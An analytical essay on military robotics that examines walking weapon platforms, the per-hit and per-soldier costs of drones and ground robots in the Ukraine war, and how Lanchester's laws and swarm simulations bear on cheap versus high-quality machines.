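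In the 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Ohio State University's Adaptive Suspension Vehicle, a six-legged machine that weighed around three tonnes and carried its own engine. Computers coordinated the legs, so the driver only had to choose a direction and speed. The vehicle walked outdoors and crossed ditches, but its payload was about 220 kg, less than a tenth of its own weight. The project ended around 1990, when its funding stopped.

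In the 1990s the Finnish company Plustech built a six-legged machine for commercial logging that could cut timber on steep ground without tearing ruts in the forest floor. John Deere, which later acquired Plustech's parent company, showed the machine widely but never sold it. Wheeled harvesters were simpler and faster, and foresters already had them.

BigDog, a 110 kg robot that Boston Dynamics built with DARPA money in 2005, could keep its balance when it slipped on ice or was kicked. Its larger successor, LS3, was meant to carry 180 kg for 20 miles. US Marines took it on an exercise in Hawaii in 2014, and it could follow them over rough country. But its petrol engine was loud enough to give away their position, and the robot was hard to repair in the field. The Marine Corps shelved it in 2015. A quieter electric robot, Spot, could carry only about a tenth as much as LS3.

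These machines could all walk. Computers have since removed the problem that stopped General Electric, but a walker still carries little for its weight and is more complicated than a truck.

Weight alone does not prevent a machine from walking. The heaviest walking machines are draglines, excavators that move around open-cast mines on broad steel shoes. Big Muskie, which worked in Ohio until 1991, weighed more than 12,000 tonnes. But it moved far more slowly than a person walks, on prepared ground, and did not face enemy fire.

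### Armed robot dogs

Soon after the 2016 US election, the defence writer P. W. Singer told VICE's *Are Robots Really the Future of War?* that legged military robots were still a "science project" and that none had been deployed. He found it hard to imagine many in use within ten years. This is still true of large machines ten years later, but armies are testing small armed ones.

US Marines fired a training version of an antitank rocket from a four-legged robot in California in 2023. In May 2024 China's army showed a robot dog with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia, and later that year the US Army tested one in Saudi Arabia as a possible defence against drones. The published accounts show that the robots can carry and fire a weapon, but they include no hit rates under realistic conditions and nothing about how long the robots would survive.

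Singer argued that legs would help robots inside buildings. People design stairs, doorways and corridors for bodies of a certain size and shape, so a robot that has to search a house benefits from moving somewhat as a person does. The Lowy Institute says ground robots in Ukraine can't search buildings. A robot dog that could would fill that gap, and it would need to carry only a rifle or a camera, so Singer's argument doesn't extend to a machine that has to carry a howitzer.

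### What happens when a walker gets bigger

If a machine doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold, because weight is proportional to volume. The strength of its legs rises only fourfold, because strength depends on their cross-sectional area. Each square centimetre of leg therefore carries twice the load.

A half-tonne walker enlarged in proportion to 15 tonnes, about the weight of a light truck-mounted rocket launcher, would be 30 times heavier and 3.1 times longer. Its legs would be only 9.7 times stronger, so each square centimetre of leg would carry 3.1 times the load. Designers can thicken the legs, and large animals such as elephants have thick, straight legs for the same reason. But thicker legs add weight that the machine has to lift and swing at every step, which leaves less for the gun and its ammunition. The 10-ton-class firefighting robot shows that heavy walkers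 are possible on flat ground.

The feet are a separate problem. A 15-tonne machine weighs about 147 kilonewtons (kN). If it has six legs and walks with three on the ground at a time, each foot carries 49 kN on average. A tracked vehicle might press on the ground with 50 to 100 kilopascals (kPa), or thousand newtons per square metre. To press as lightly as that, each foot needs an area of 0.5 to 1 square metre:

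- At 100 kPa, 49 ÷ 100 = 0.49 square metres, a round foot about 80 cm across.
- At 50 kPa, 49 ÷ 50 = 0.98 square metres, a round foot about 1.1 metres across.

The average also understates the load on the walker's middle foot. Six-legged machines usually stand on the front and back legs of one side and the middle leg of the other. If the legs are evenly spaced and the weight is central, that middle foot carries half the machine's weight, about 74 kN, and needs an area of 0.7 to 1.5 square metres. Setting the middle legs farther out evens the load but makes the machine wider.

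The walker therefore needs feet the size of café tables to keep from sinking into soft ground, but feet that large are clumsy among rocks and tree stumps, where smaller ones could step between the obstacles. Ukraine's black soil in spring and autumn is about the worst ground for it.

### Recoil, fuel and hiding

A howitzer also has to stay upright when it fires. Suppose a 45 kg shell leaves the barrel at 800 metres a second. Its momentum alone would send a 15-tonne machine backwards at 2.4 metres a second if nothing held it. Recoil brakes spread the push over a longer time, but even over a tenth of a second the average force would be 360 kN, almost two and a half times the machine's weight. The propellant gas adds to this force, and a muzzle brake reduces it.

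Many truck-mounted howitzers lower a spade or jacks to the ground before they fire. A walker could spread its feet and rest its body on the ground, which might work well on a slope where a truck couldn't level itself. But its joints would have to survive the recoil from thousands of shots. Rockets would be easier to carry, because most of the exhaust leaves through the back of the tube and the launcher gets a much smaller push.

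Walking also takes more energy than rolling on wheels. Engineers compare vehicles by dividing the energy they use by their weight and the distance they travel. For wheels on a firm dirt road, the result is roughly 0.05. In 2013 MIT engineers reported about 0.5 for the Cheetah, an electric running robot they had designed for efficiency, and about 15 for BigDog, whose petrol engine wasted most of its fuel as heat. For a 15-tonne machine, 0.05 comes to about 7 megajoules per kilometre and 0.5 to about 74, so even an efficient walker might burn ten times as much fuel as a wheeled vehicle. A large walker may do better than a small one, and the gap narrows in mud, where wheels waste a lot of energy pressing out a continuous rut. But artillery spends most of its travelling time on roads and tracks, where wheels use much less energy than legs.

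A large walking robot would also be easy for drones to spot. Kottasová and colleagues point out that Ukraine's ground robots are much harder to see than larger vehicles, and Russian drone crews still hunt them. A 15-tonne walker would stand taller than most trucks, with a hot engine and exposed hoses at every joint. With six legs, it might be able to limp away after losing one, whereas a tank with a broken track is stuck, but it would still be in full view of the next drone.

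### Howitzers that already do without most of their crew

Armies can automate a gun without changing how it moves. Sweden's Archer, which Ukraine also uses, is a 155 mm howitzer on the chassis of a six-wheeled quarry truck. It loads from a magazine, and its crew of three or four aim and fire it without leaving the armoured cab. Germany's RCH 155 needs a crew of two, with nobody in the turret. The US Army's experimental launcher drives without anyone on board.

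The remaining people mostly drive, watch for danger and decide when to fire, so an army that wants to remove them needs driving software, remote control and secure links. All of these are easier to add to a truck than to a walking machine, which also has to plan where to put each foot.

Speed protects the gun as well. After firing, a crew wants to move before enemy shells or drones arrive. In five minutes, a wheeled howitzer doing 40 km/h on a farm track covers 3.3 km, while a walker doing 5 km/h covers about 400 metres. Tracked vehicles are slower than wheeled ones on roads, but they cope with mud and carry heavy guns with little trouble, so an army that must cross soft ground already has a proven option.

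### Where legs would earn their cost

Legs have the clearest advantage on firm but broken ground, such as boulder fields, steep mountain paths and terraced slopes. A walker can cross with only a series of places to stand, where wheels and tracks would need a continuous strip of ground. Contractors in the Alps already use "walking excavators", which have wheels on jointed legs to brace themselves on slopes too steep for an ordinary digger. Wheeled legs are probably the better design for a weapon too, since the machine can roll wherever there is a road.

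In the mountains, though, a big gun may be the wrong load. Armies used to carry mountain artillery in pieces on mules. A walking robot with LS3's 180 kg payload could carry an 81 mm mortar, which weighs about 40 kg, and around 30 bombs for it. Because this robot would be much smaller than walking artillery, it would avoid most of the problems with feet and leg strength.

Even the mule would have to compete with heavy drones, which already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of Ukraine's most forward positions and carried attack robots over the front in Operation Vivaldi. A 15-tonne walker would be worth building only where the load is too heavy to fly, no track leads to the firing position, the ground is hard enough for small feet, and the walker can stay unseen for some time. Few battlefields meet all these conditions, and an army that expected to fight on one could instead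 buy longer-range guns or rockets and fire them from the nearest road.

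## What a machine costs compared with a soldier

Cody's figure of $1,000 for a drone covers one flight and no crew, while the $100,000 for a soldier covers roughly a year of watching, shooting, carrying supplies and holding ground. Cody compares the two figures directly and concludes that an army could have 100,000 drones for the price of 1,000 infantrymen. A fairer comparison would include everything an army spends on each and what it gets done for the money.

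By that count, machines are already cheaper at striking soldiers and vehicles in the open, and probably at carrying supplies through the kill zone. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for holding ground. The best-known price, less than $1,000 for each Russian casualty, excludes most of what Ukraine pays.

### What a soldier costs

In 2024 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Dzhigyr, said that providing for one soldier cost UAH 1.2 million, then about $30,000, not counting his weapon. He didn't say what period this covered, according to Telishevska's *Providing one soldier of the Armed Forces costs 1.2 million hryvnias*, though Online.UA gives it as a yearly cost.

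An infantryman's pay alone now exceeds that. Contracts that Ukraine introduced in June 2026 pay infantrymen UAH 300,000 a month on average and at most UAH 460,000, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Transformation of the Defence Forces of Ukraine*. Hromadske's *Ukraine introduces new military reform, promising higher salaries* converts these sums to $6,700 and $10,300. Front-line pay had been about $2,500 a month, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Plans Higher Pay, Phased Demobilization Under Army Reform*.

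A soldier has to have a very hard month to earn the average of UAH 300,000. Base pay is UAH 20,000 a month, and he gets another UAH 10,000 for each day in a fighting position, UAH 20,000 for each day hunting small enemy groups or evacuating the wounded, and UAH 40,000 for each day of assault. At the lowest daily rate, he would need 28 days in position to reach the average. On leave he gets UAH 30,000.

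Training a soldier costs much less than a year's pay. Six weeks of basic training cost about UAH 200,000, and training in a specialty adds UAH 100,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Training one soldier-shooter costs about UAH 200,000*. In 112.ua's *Ukraine Spends $5,000 Per Soldier on Training, Lawmaker Reveals*, a Ukrainian lawmaker gives a similar figure of $5,000 for a 50-day course. At the current rate of about 45 hryvnias to the dollar, a full year at average infantry pay plus training comes to roughly $85,000, not counting food, transport, weapons and hospital care.

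If a soldier dies, his family may receive UAH 15 million, about $335,000. The state pays UAH 3 million at once and the rest over 80 months, Ukrainian News reports. Each percentage point of risk that a soldier dies in a given year therefore raises the state's expected cost for him by as much as $3,350. Some families receive much less than UAH 15 million. Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Payment in connection with the death of a serviceman* describes a mother who was awarded about UAH 2 million and took her case to the Supreme Court. One-time disability payments range from about $19,000 to $30,000, according to 112.ua, but they don't cover years of treatment.

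In the first half of 2025, Russia spent about $5.1 billion on signing bonuses, $11.1 billion on pay and $9.8 billion on the wounded and the families of the dead, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Personnel Costs Hit Record High* (2025). The estimates come from Re: Russia (2025), a group of exiled academics, which put the force in Ukraine at about 600,000. Dividing the $26 billion total by that number gives about $43,000 per soldier for six months, or $87,000 a year at the same rate. More than a third of the money went to the wounded and bereaved.

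A new recruit costs more than a soldier who has already served a year. Re: Russia's *The Contract System Has Broken Down* estimates that a recruit earns about 5.5 million roubles, more than $60,000, in his first year. That seems to include his signing bonus, which averages 2.74 million roubles in the 24 best-paying regions. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 29/2025* (2025) estimates average pay at 240,000 roubles a month, which would make up the rest.

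Those bonuses rose by about 40% between June 2025 and May 2026, yet fewer men signed up. Kluge's *Russian recruitment fell by 20% in Q1/2026* bases that estimate on regional budgets. Official figures show a smaller decline, from more than 210,000 contracts in the first half of 2025 to around 200,000 a year later, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026). Either way, Russia now pays more to recruit each soldier. Re: Russia attributes the decline to heavier losses, contracts with no real end date and stories of commanders who extort money from their men.

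For American soldiers, Cody cites a 2013 study that put the cost of recruiting, training and moving a soldier to a first post at about $60,000, and a 2015 Congressional Budget Office estimate of $135,200 a year for each member of the armed forces, benefits included. At those prices, three years of service would cost about $466,000. The cost would be considerably higher today.

| | Ukraine (infantry) | Russia | United States |
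|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a soldier to the unit | $5,000–7,000 for training | $19,000–35,000 regional signing bonus, training extra | $60,000 (2013) |
| One year | About $80,000 in pay | About $37,000 in pay | $135,200 with benefits (2015) |
| Payment after a death | Up to $335,000 | About $190,000–220,000 | $100,000, plus life insurance of up to $500,000 |

These are costs to a government, which differ from costs to a country. A death payment moves money from taxpayers to a family that will spend most of it within the country. The country does lose the decades of work the dead soldier would have done, but that loss doesn't appear in defence budgets.

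### What the machines cost to buy

Cody prices an FPV drone at $300 to $1,000. In dev.ua's *It costs up to $5,000 to kill one Russian infantryman*, Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands Ukraine's Achilles drone regiment, says 100 of them cost UAH 2 million, or about $450 each. In an interview summarised in LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Russia had cut the price of its larger Molniya drone from $3,000 to $4,000 down to $1,500 while raising its payload to 10 kg. He added that Russia had ordered 1.1 million of them.

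The price depends heavily on who is buying. The American Switchblade costs about $58,000 on paper, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024), and perhaps $80,000 with training and spare parts. A Ukrainian infantryman's annual pay would buy almost 180 FPV drones, while the annual cost of an American soldier, at the 2015 price, would buy two Switchblades. The high cost of American soldiers ought to favour machines, but American machines have so far been expensive too.

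Ukraine's ground robots cost from a few thousand dollars for a simple carrier to tens of thousands for an armed one. About 550 models are in service, so an average price would mean little. The calculations below assume that a cargo robot costs $15,000, a round number rather than a quoted price.

Nobody sells walking artillery, so its price can only be guessed. Cody puts the M777, a towed howitzer, at $2–4 million. It weighs about 4 tonnes, which would leave 11 tonnes for the legs and body of a 15-tonne walker. At an excavator's price of around $10 per kilogram, those 11 tonnes would add only $110,000. Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot that weighs about 32 kg, went on sale for $74,500. At its price per kilogram, they would add about $25 million. A hypothetical price of $10 million lies between the two, and would also buy 20,000 FPV drones at $500 each. Most of the uncertainty is in the legs, which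 a truck-mounted howitzer doesn't need.

### From the price of a drone to the cost of a hit

Most drones miss, so the cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share that hit. A $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 a hit. If $75 of terminal guidance software raises the success rate to 75%, the cost falls to about $770. Those success rates come from interviews, not trials, but the software would pay for itself even if it raised the rate only from 15% to 18%.

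The same calculation gives a high cost per hit for other weapons. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs $35,000 and hits its target less than 10% of the time, so each hit costs more than $350,000. Its targets are usually worth far more than a dugout, though. An unguided 155 mm shell costs the United States about $3,000 to make. At the 0.5 to 1.5% efficiency that one Ukrainian drone operator published for artillery, a hit would cost $200,000 to $600,000, though many shells aren't meant to hit anyone.

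None of these figures includes the crew. The Straits Times reported that even the smallest drone can have a crew of up to six. Under the new Ukrainian contracts, drone and ground-robot operators earn between UAH 30,000 and 120,000 a month, or more if they work on the front line. A crew of six, each earning UAH 120,000 (about $2,700), costs roughly $16,000 a month.

Pay per hit depends on how often the crew succeeds. In NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026), Brovdi says the average strike crew in Ukraine's forces makes about three confirmed hits on enemy soldiers a month, while comparable crews in his own branch make 15.2. At three hits a month, a six-person crew's pay comes to more than $5,000 per hit, well above the cost of the drones.

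The table starts from a crew that launches 20 drones a month, which scores three hits at a 15% success rate and 15 at 75%. These results are close to Brovdi's two figures, although his better crews probably also have better pilots and busier sectors. In the last two rows, one operator flies several drones at once, which cuts the crew to four. Those rows assume that the crew still goes into action 20 times a month and that the group-flying software costs nothing extra.

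| Crew and drones | Hits a month | Drones per hit | Pay per hit | Total per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, one $500 drone at a time, 15% succeed | 3 | $3,330 | $5,360 | $8,700 |
| Six people, one $575 drone at a time, 75% succeed | 15 | $770 | $1,070 | $1,840 |
| Four people, three $575 drones at a time, 75% succeed | 45 | $770 | $240 | $1,000 |
| Four people, 25 $575 drones at a time, 75% succeed | 375 | $770 | $30 | $800 |

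Terminal guidance saves more in crew time than in drones, because the crew wastes fewer flights. Flying three drones at once saves about another $840 a hit. Going from three to 25 saves only $200 more, since by then drones make up nearly all the cost. That extra saving also assumes that four people can prepare 500 drones a month and that there are enough targets, and both seem doubtful. All these savings would be smaller for a busier crew. If the six people in the first row launched 100 drones a month, their pay would come to about $1,070 a hit.

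Small groups would therefore give an army short of money most of the benefit, but an army short of people would gain much more from large ones, because four people could in principle do what now takes a whole company. Russia is still adding drone troops instead. By Brovdi's count, it had 86,000 at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by May, and it planned to have 168,000 by the end of the year.

Pilots also need training, which probably costs a small fraction of the UAH 5 million (about $110,000) per pilot that Fedorenko estimates. He says a pilot needs at least 100 practice flights, and he counts a new drone for each flight and adds indirect costs. His total would make a pilot many times more expensive to train than a rifleman. But his regiment spends only UAH 2.5 million a month on training, enough for six pilots a year at that rate, so it must reuse most of its practice drones or train pilots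 on simulators.

Communications and maintenance are harder to price. Crews need radios, satellite terminals, relay drones, vehicles, generators and a workshop. Fedorenko puts the cost of fully equipping a drone regiment, from first-aid kits to jammers, at about UAH 10 billion, or $220 million. There are no public figures for how long that equipment lasts or how many hits the regiment makes with it.

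### Where the price of $878 comes from

In March 2026 Brovdi told *The Economist* that killing one Russian soldier cost $878 in matériel. *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (Mazurenko, 2026) also limits the figure to matériel, a qualification that many later versions drop. According to data Brovdi shared with Reuters, the average over the past year was about $918 by June (*Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, 2026). Reuters couldn't verify that figure.

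The $918 price per casualty covers only matériel, so it excludes pay, training and compensation. It may also exclude some of the drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) gives Brovdi's totals for the twelve months to June as 102,000 Russians killed or wounded, 360,000 targets hit and 1.7 million sorties. At about 17 sorties per casualty, each sortie would cost $55, about an eighth of the price of an FPV drone.

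Many of those sorties were probably flown by scout and bomber drones that came back. Others struck vehicles and antennas, and Brovdi may count the cost of those separately. But $918 for each of 102,000 casualties comes to only $94 million for the whole branch. Fedorenko says a single drone regiment spends about UAH 1 billion a month on drones, or roughly $270 million a year. Even if he meant what a fully supplied regiment should spend, $918 can hardly be the branch's total drone spending divided by the number of casualties.

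It is also unclear whether the $918 is a cost per death or also counts the wounded. Reuters writes that Brovdi's forces "killed" more than 50,900 Russians in the first five months of 2026. RazomUA, a minor outlet, breaks the branch's figures for a whole year into 53,477 killed and 46,605 wounded. If both were right, fewer than 2,600 Russians would have died in the other seven months. Reuters' figure almost certainly includes the wounded, and the $918 probably does too. If so, the cost per death is about $1,700 by RazomUA's split.

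The claim that the cost has fallen is even weaker. *Scaling to autonomous war drones*, a TechLetters newsletter, puts the material cost at about $1,650 in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. It attributes the 2026 figures to Ukrainian commanders and officials but names no source for the 2024 figure. It extrapolates the decline to reach $270 to $400 in 2030, which it calls aggressive, and gives $500 to $900 as a more cautious estimate.

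Two figures are weak evidence of a trend, especially when nobody knows whether they measure the same thing. At RazomUA's share of deaths among casualties, $878 per casualty equals about $1,640 per death, so a switch from counting deaths to counting all casualties could account for the whole decline. There is no evidence of such a switch, and better guidance gives good reason to expect that the cost did fall somewhat, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much.

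### What happens when the people are counted

Reuters reports that Brovdi's branch makes up 2.5% of Ukraine's armed forces, which is 22,500 people if those forces number about 900,000. Their wages would come to between $180 million and $720 million a year at the lowest and highest standard monthly pay for drone operators, or about $1,800 to $7,100 for each of the 102,000 casualties. Wages alone probably cost more than the matériel Brovdi counts. Charging all the wages to casualties is unfair, because the branch also destroys air defences and fuel depots, but it is less misleading than leaving wages out.

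Commanders elsewhere give higher prices. Maksym Golubok, chief of staff of the Khartiia brigade, told Forbes that killing a Russian infantryman costs up to $5,000 on average, and that he wants to cut this to $100. He says people are the unit's most expensive component, since a drone "doesn't fly itself". According to dev.ua's account of the interview, he also put the brigade's spending at about $1 million a day. At $5,000 a death, that would mean a single brigade kills 200 Russians a day, when the whole drone branch claims 337 casualties. So his price must also exclude a large part of the brigade's costs.

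In 2024 a commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told two American writers that $100 million would keep his drone unit in the field for a year and pay for 5,000 lethal strikes, or $20,000 each. He was asking for money, so he had reason to promise a lot. Yet his figure is more than 20 times Brovdi's, it seems mainly because he was counting the cost of the whole unit.

The broadest measure of cost is Ukraine's total war spending. In September 2025 Ukraine was spending $172 million a day from its budget on the war, including wages, weapons and support for the wounded and bereaved, according to Babaiev in *Ukraine's daily war spending hits $172 million amid Russian invasion*. Zelensky claimed that more than 35,000 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026. Dividing a month of spending at the September rate by that number gives almost $150,000 per casualty. This is an upper limit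 on the cost per casualty for drone crews, because much of the money goes on air defence and other work they don't do. But drone crews depend on the rest of the army, and Brovdi's branch alone has 15 connected functions, including jamming, surveillance and making explosives, according to *Ukraine is already "attriting" Russian army faster than it is replenished*.

Even spending $20,000 on drones to kill one Russian soldier would be a good exchange for Ukraine. For each soldier who dies, Russia owes his family about $200,000 and must also pay a signing bonus to replace him. But Russia pays in roubles, which it can print and which stay in its economy, while Ukraine has to import many of its drone parts. The shortage of recruits probably hurts Russia more than the cost of compensation.

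Counting hits also overstates the enemy's permanent losses, because two crews may hit the same man and a lightly wounded soldier may be back within weeks. To know what its money buys, an army would need to count the soldiers and vehicles that never return, which it can't do from the video.

### Watching

A soldier's pay covers four kinds of work, so a cheap strike replaces only some of that work. Drones took over watching first, but nobody seems to have published what an hour of it costs.

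A rough calculation suggests that keeping a drone in the air costs about four times as much per hour as paying two soldiers in a forward post. At the new rates, the soldiers together earn about $480 a day, or $20 an hour. If a $3,000 quadcopter lasts for 100 half-hour flights, it costs $60 an hour. The six people working in shifts to keep one in the air add about $22, for a total of about $82 an hour.

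It can also see several kilometres of ground, while the soldiers may see a few hundred metres, and nobody dies when it is shot down. If it watches more than four times as much ground as the soldiers do, it costs less per area covered. In fog or high wind it may see nothing, while the soldiers remain in position.

### Striking

Drones are clearly cheaper per hit than infantrymen. To match a drone crew's cost of $1,840 a hit, an infantryman on average pay would have to hit three or four enemy soldiers a month. To match even the least productive crew in the table, at $8,700 a hit, he would need to hit about three every four months.

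If drones cause 70 to 80% of the 35,000 monthly Russian casualties that Zelensky claims, then artillery, mines and infantry together cause the other 7,000 to 10,500. Ukraine has tens of thousands of infantrymen, so each almost certainly causes only a small fraction of one casualty a month on average. Drones also have a cost advantage against tanks, since even ten hits at $8,700 each would cost far less than the $4.5 million that Cody gives as the price of a T-90M. The advantage is smaller against a soldier in a cellar, where a crew may use up many drones without reaching him.

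### Carrying

Ground robots are probably cheaper than soldiers for carrying supplies through the kill zone, because soldiers risk being killed there. Ukraine seems to complete at least seven missions for each robot it loses. At that rate, a $15,000 robot would cost at most about $2,100 a mission, plus $360 for a day's pay for the four people who run it.

Soldiers would need about ten trips to carry one robot's load of 200 kg. At one day's front-line bonus per trip, they would earn about $2,200, slightly less than the robot costs. But a soldier could die on any trip, and the state would then owe the family $335,000. The robot becomes cheaper once the risk of death per trip is above roughly one in 10,000.

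Near Kupiansk, where robots last only three or four missions, each mission could cost $5,000 before wages. Even there, a robot is cheaper than a soldier if more than about one soldier would die in every 1,000 trips. Soldiers on foot surely die more often than that, although neither army publishes the rate. Robots don't have this advantage behind the kill zone, where trucks can drive safely.

### Holding ground

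An armed robot reportedly held a position for 45 days. Two soldiers in its place would have earned about $21,000 over that time. An armed robot might cost more than that to buy, but it could be used again. Nobody has published the cost of the people who supported the 45-day deployment.

Livingstone reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. At average infantry pay, 12 people cost about $80,000 a month, which is very little for that much front. They can hold it only because drone crews, minefields and artillery stop most attackers before they arrive. The full cost per kilometre includes all of these, and a fair comparison would set that cost and the ground lost against those for a similar stretch held by more soldiers and fewer drones.

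Ukraine's spending gives some idea of what infantry are still worth. The first phase of its army reform, which includes the pay rises, cost about UAH 60 billion, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *First phase of the Defence Forces of Ukraine transformation*. At Fedorenko's price, that would have bought 3 million FPV drones. Ukraine already had more drones than almost any other army, and it spent the money on soldiers. It now pays the average infantryman two and a half times the standard maximum for a drone pilot, because it can't find enough people willing to sit in the dugouts.

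## When numbers beat quality, and what defences change

Most enemies can do a good deal to prevent a hit, which makes its cost harder to work out than it is against a target that can do little. A cheap machine that would lose to a better one needs others beside it to win, and how many it needs depends on whether they can all fire at once. Three times the numbers can make up for a ninefold disadvantage in quality if every machine can fire at once, but it takes nine times the numbers if they fight one at a time.

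### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov in Russia separately worked out equations for losses in battle. Lanchester's square law describes a fight in which every unit can see and hit an enemy, and moves on to another as soon as it has destroyed the last. Suppose A units fight B units, each unit on the first side destroys enemies at a rate a, and each on the second side does so at a rate b. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

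- dA/dt = −bB
- dB/dt = −aA

So aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. The side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers wins, and the difference determines how many of its units survive. Numbers are squared because doubling a side's size doubles both the shots it fires and the targets the enemy must destroy.

The linear law covers two other kinds of fight. In one, fighters meet in a series of duels, as on a narrow bridge, where extra fighters have to wait their turn. In the other, both sides fire blindly into an area, so a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit (dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB). In both cases aA − bB stays constant, and a side's strength is its quality times its numbers, rather than its quality times its numbers squared.

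### 300 good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

ScienceBlog illustrates RAND's report on AI and warfare with a battle between 300 superior autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper aircraft. Each fighter has a 9-to-1 edge. Under the square law, the cheaper aircraft win:

- The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The cheaper aircraft's strength is 950² = 902,500.
- The square root of the difference is about 304, so 304 of the 950 survive.

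Under the linear law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the cheaper side's 950. They win easily, and about 194 of them survive. ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper side wins "every time", but that holds only if every aircraft can fire at once. Even then it wins narrowly, and it would lose with fewer than 900 aircraft.

ScienceBlog describes the 9-to-1 edge as nine enemies killed for every fighter lost. Under the square law, though, the cheaper side loses 646 aircraft in this battle and the fighters' side loses 300, a ratio of about 2 to 1. So the nine has to mean that each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as a cheaper aircraft does. If the fighters killed nine enemies for each loss, however many they faced, the linear law would apply and they would win.

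The cheaper aircraft must also arrive together. If they come in two waves of 475, the fighters beat each in turn and finish with about 200 aircraft. Replacing losses faster than the enemy may therefore not be enough for factories to win a war. A side that sends each month's output straight to the front may lose it piece by piece to a smaller, better force that the same machines could have beaten if commanders had saved them up. Under the linear law, saving them up makes no difference.

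The two laws also lead to different advice on what to buy. For a given budget, cheap aircraft win under the square law if they cost less than a third as much as aircraft nine times better, because the square root of nine is three. Under the linear law they have to cost less than a ninth as much. RAND's estimate of a 4.7-fold gap between a robotic fighter and a crewed one falls between the two. An air force that trusts the square law should therefore buy the cheap aircraft, and one that trusts the linear law should buy the good ones. (RAND's cost estimate and its ninefold edge describe different pairs of aircraft, so this only shows how much depends on the law.)

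The ninefold figure comes from a comparison of fighter aircraft in 1945. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have been enough to win. The researchers suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy of similar strength.

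One aircraft from one war is weak evidence for a ceiling. The Me 262 also lost under conditions the square law doesn't describe. American pilots caught many of the jets as they took off or landed, when they couldn't use their speed, and Germany was running out of fuel and trained pilots. Numbers still mattered, because the Allies had enough fighters to patrol the airfields, but that advantage came from choosing where to fight.

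### What the battle records show

The square law has matched real battles poorly when tested. In a paper for the Royal Air Force's journal, Horwood, MacKay and Price used data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow the law, and that the relation between numbers and losses differs between attackers and defenders. These findings count against RAND's example, which applies the square law to air combat and treats the two sides alike.

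The law also fits large land battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical data. None could establish the square law, and the institute says none really established the linear law either. The institute has its own combat model, so it is not neutral, but its only part in eight of the nine tests was supplying the data. At least three of the tests used the same battle, Kursk in 1943, so the nine are not all independent evidence.

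In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes searched for the values in the equations that best matched each day's losses. For the Ardennes, the German offensive of December 1944, their best versions explained only about 30% of the variation, and no law fit clearly better than the others. Lucas and John Dinges later counted only the troops who were fighting at Kursk each day. On that count, the linear law explained about 62% of the variation and the square law 29%.

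*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already found that neither law fitted the Ardennes, even with air sorties added. A third pattern fitted better, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and hardly on the enemy's. That might happen when a larger army has more people within the enemy's reach, while most of the enemy's weapons are elsewhere.

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. The analyst J. H. Engel found that the law closely matched American strength from day to day, but he had no daily figures for Japanese losses, and few people afterwards checked whether other laws would fit the battle equally well.

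These tests don't rule out the square law for a single clash. A campaign combines thousands of small fights with marches, rest days and bad weather, so each fight might follow the square law even if the daily totals don't. But the tests do show that nobody should assume the square law holds. In most battles, many units can't see or can't reach an enemy, and either problem moves the result closer to the linear law.

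Both of Lanchester's laws describe units that keep shooting until something destroys them, which fits an FPV drone crew better than a single drone. An army with ten times as many drones therefore doesn't have ten times as many such units unless it also has the crews, or the software, to send the drones together.

### Simulated swarms

No army has yet fought a battle between large swarms, so researchers have to simulate one. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates one swarm attacking a valuable target and another protecting it. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls with distance. The attackers steer around the defenders, and the defenders fly straight at the middle of the attacking swarm.

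In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers flew around the defenders, who turned to chase them. The attackers then destroyed all 40 defenders and the target. The difference in steering was enough to decide the battle, and neither of Lanchester's laws includes it.

Clark and colleagues then varied the numbers, firing rates and weapon ranges, and looked for a formula that fitted the results. They express the strength of the attack as an effective number of attackers:

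effective number = A × actual number × (attackers' firing rate ÷ defenders' firing rate)^0.6

The factor A depends on r, the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers'. If r is at least about 0.6, A is roughly 5e^(−1.8r). The defenders need about twice the effective number to stop every attacker.

Under the square law, the exponent would be 0.5, because a side can offset the enemy's advantage in quality by multiplying its numbers by the square root of that advantage. Under the linear law, it would be 1. The exponent of 0.6 in these simulated battles is closer to the square law, as one would expect when most drones can reach an enemy. At 0.6, though, it would take about 1,120 cheap aircraft to match RAND's 300, more than the 950 in the example. This estimate is rough because the simulations didn't include a ninefold advantage in firing rate.

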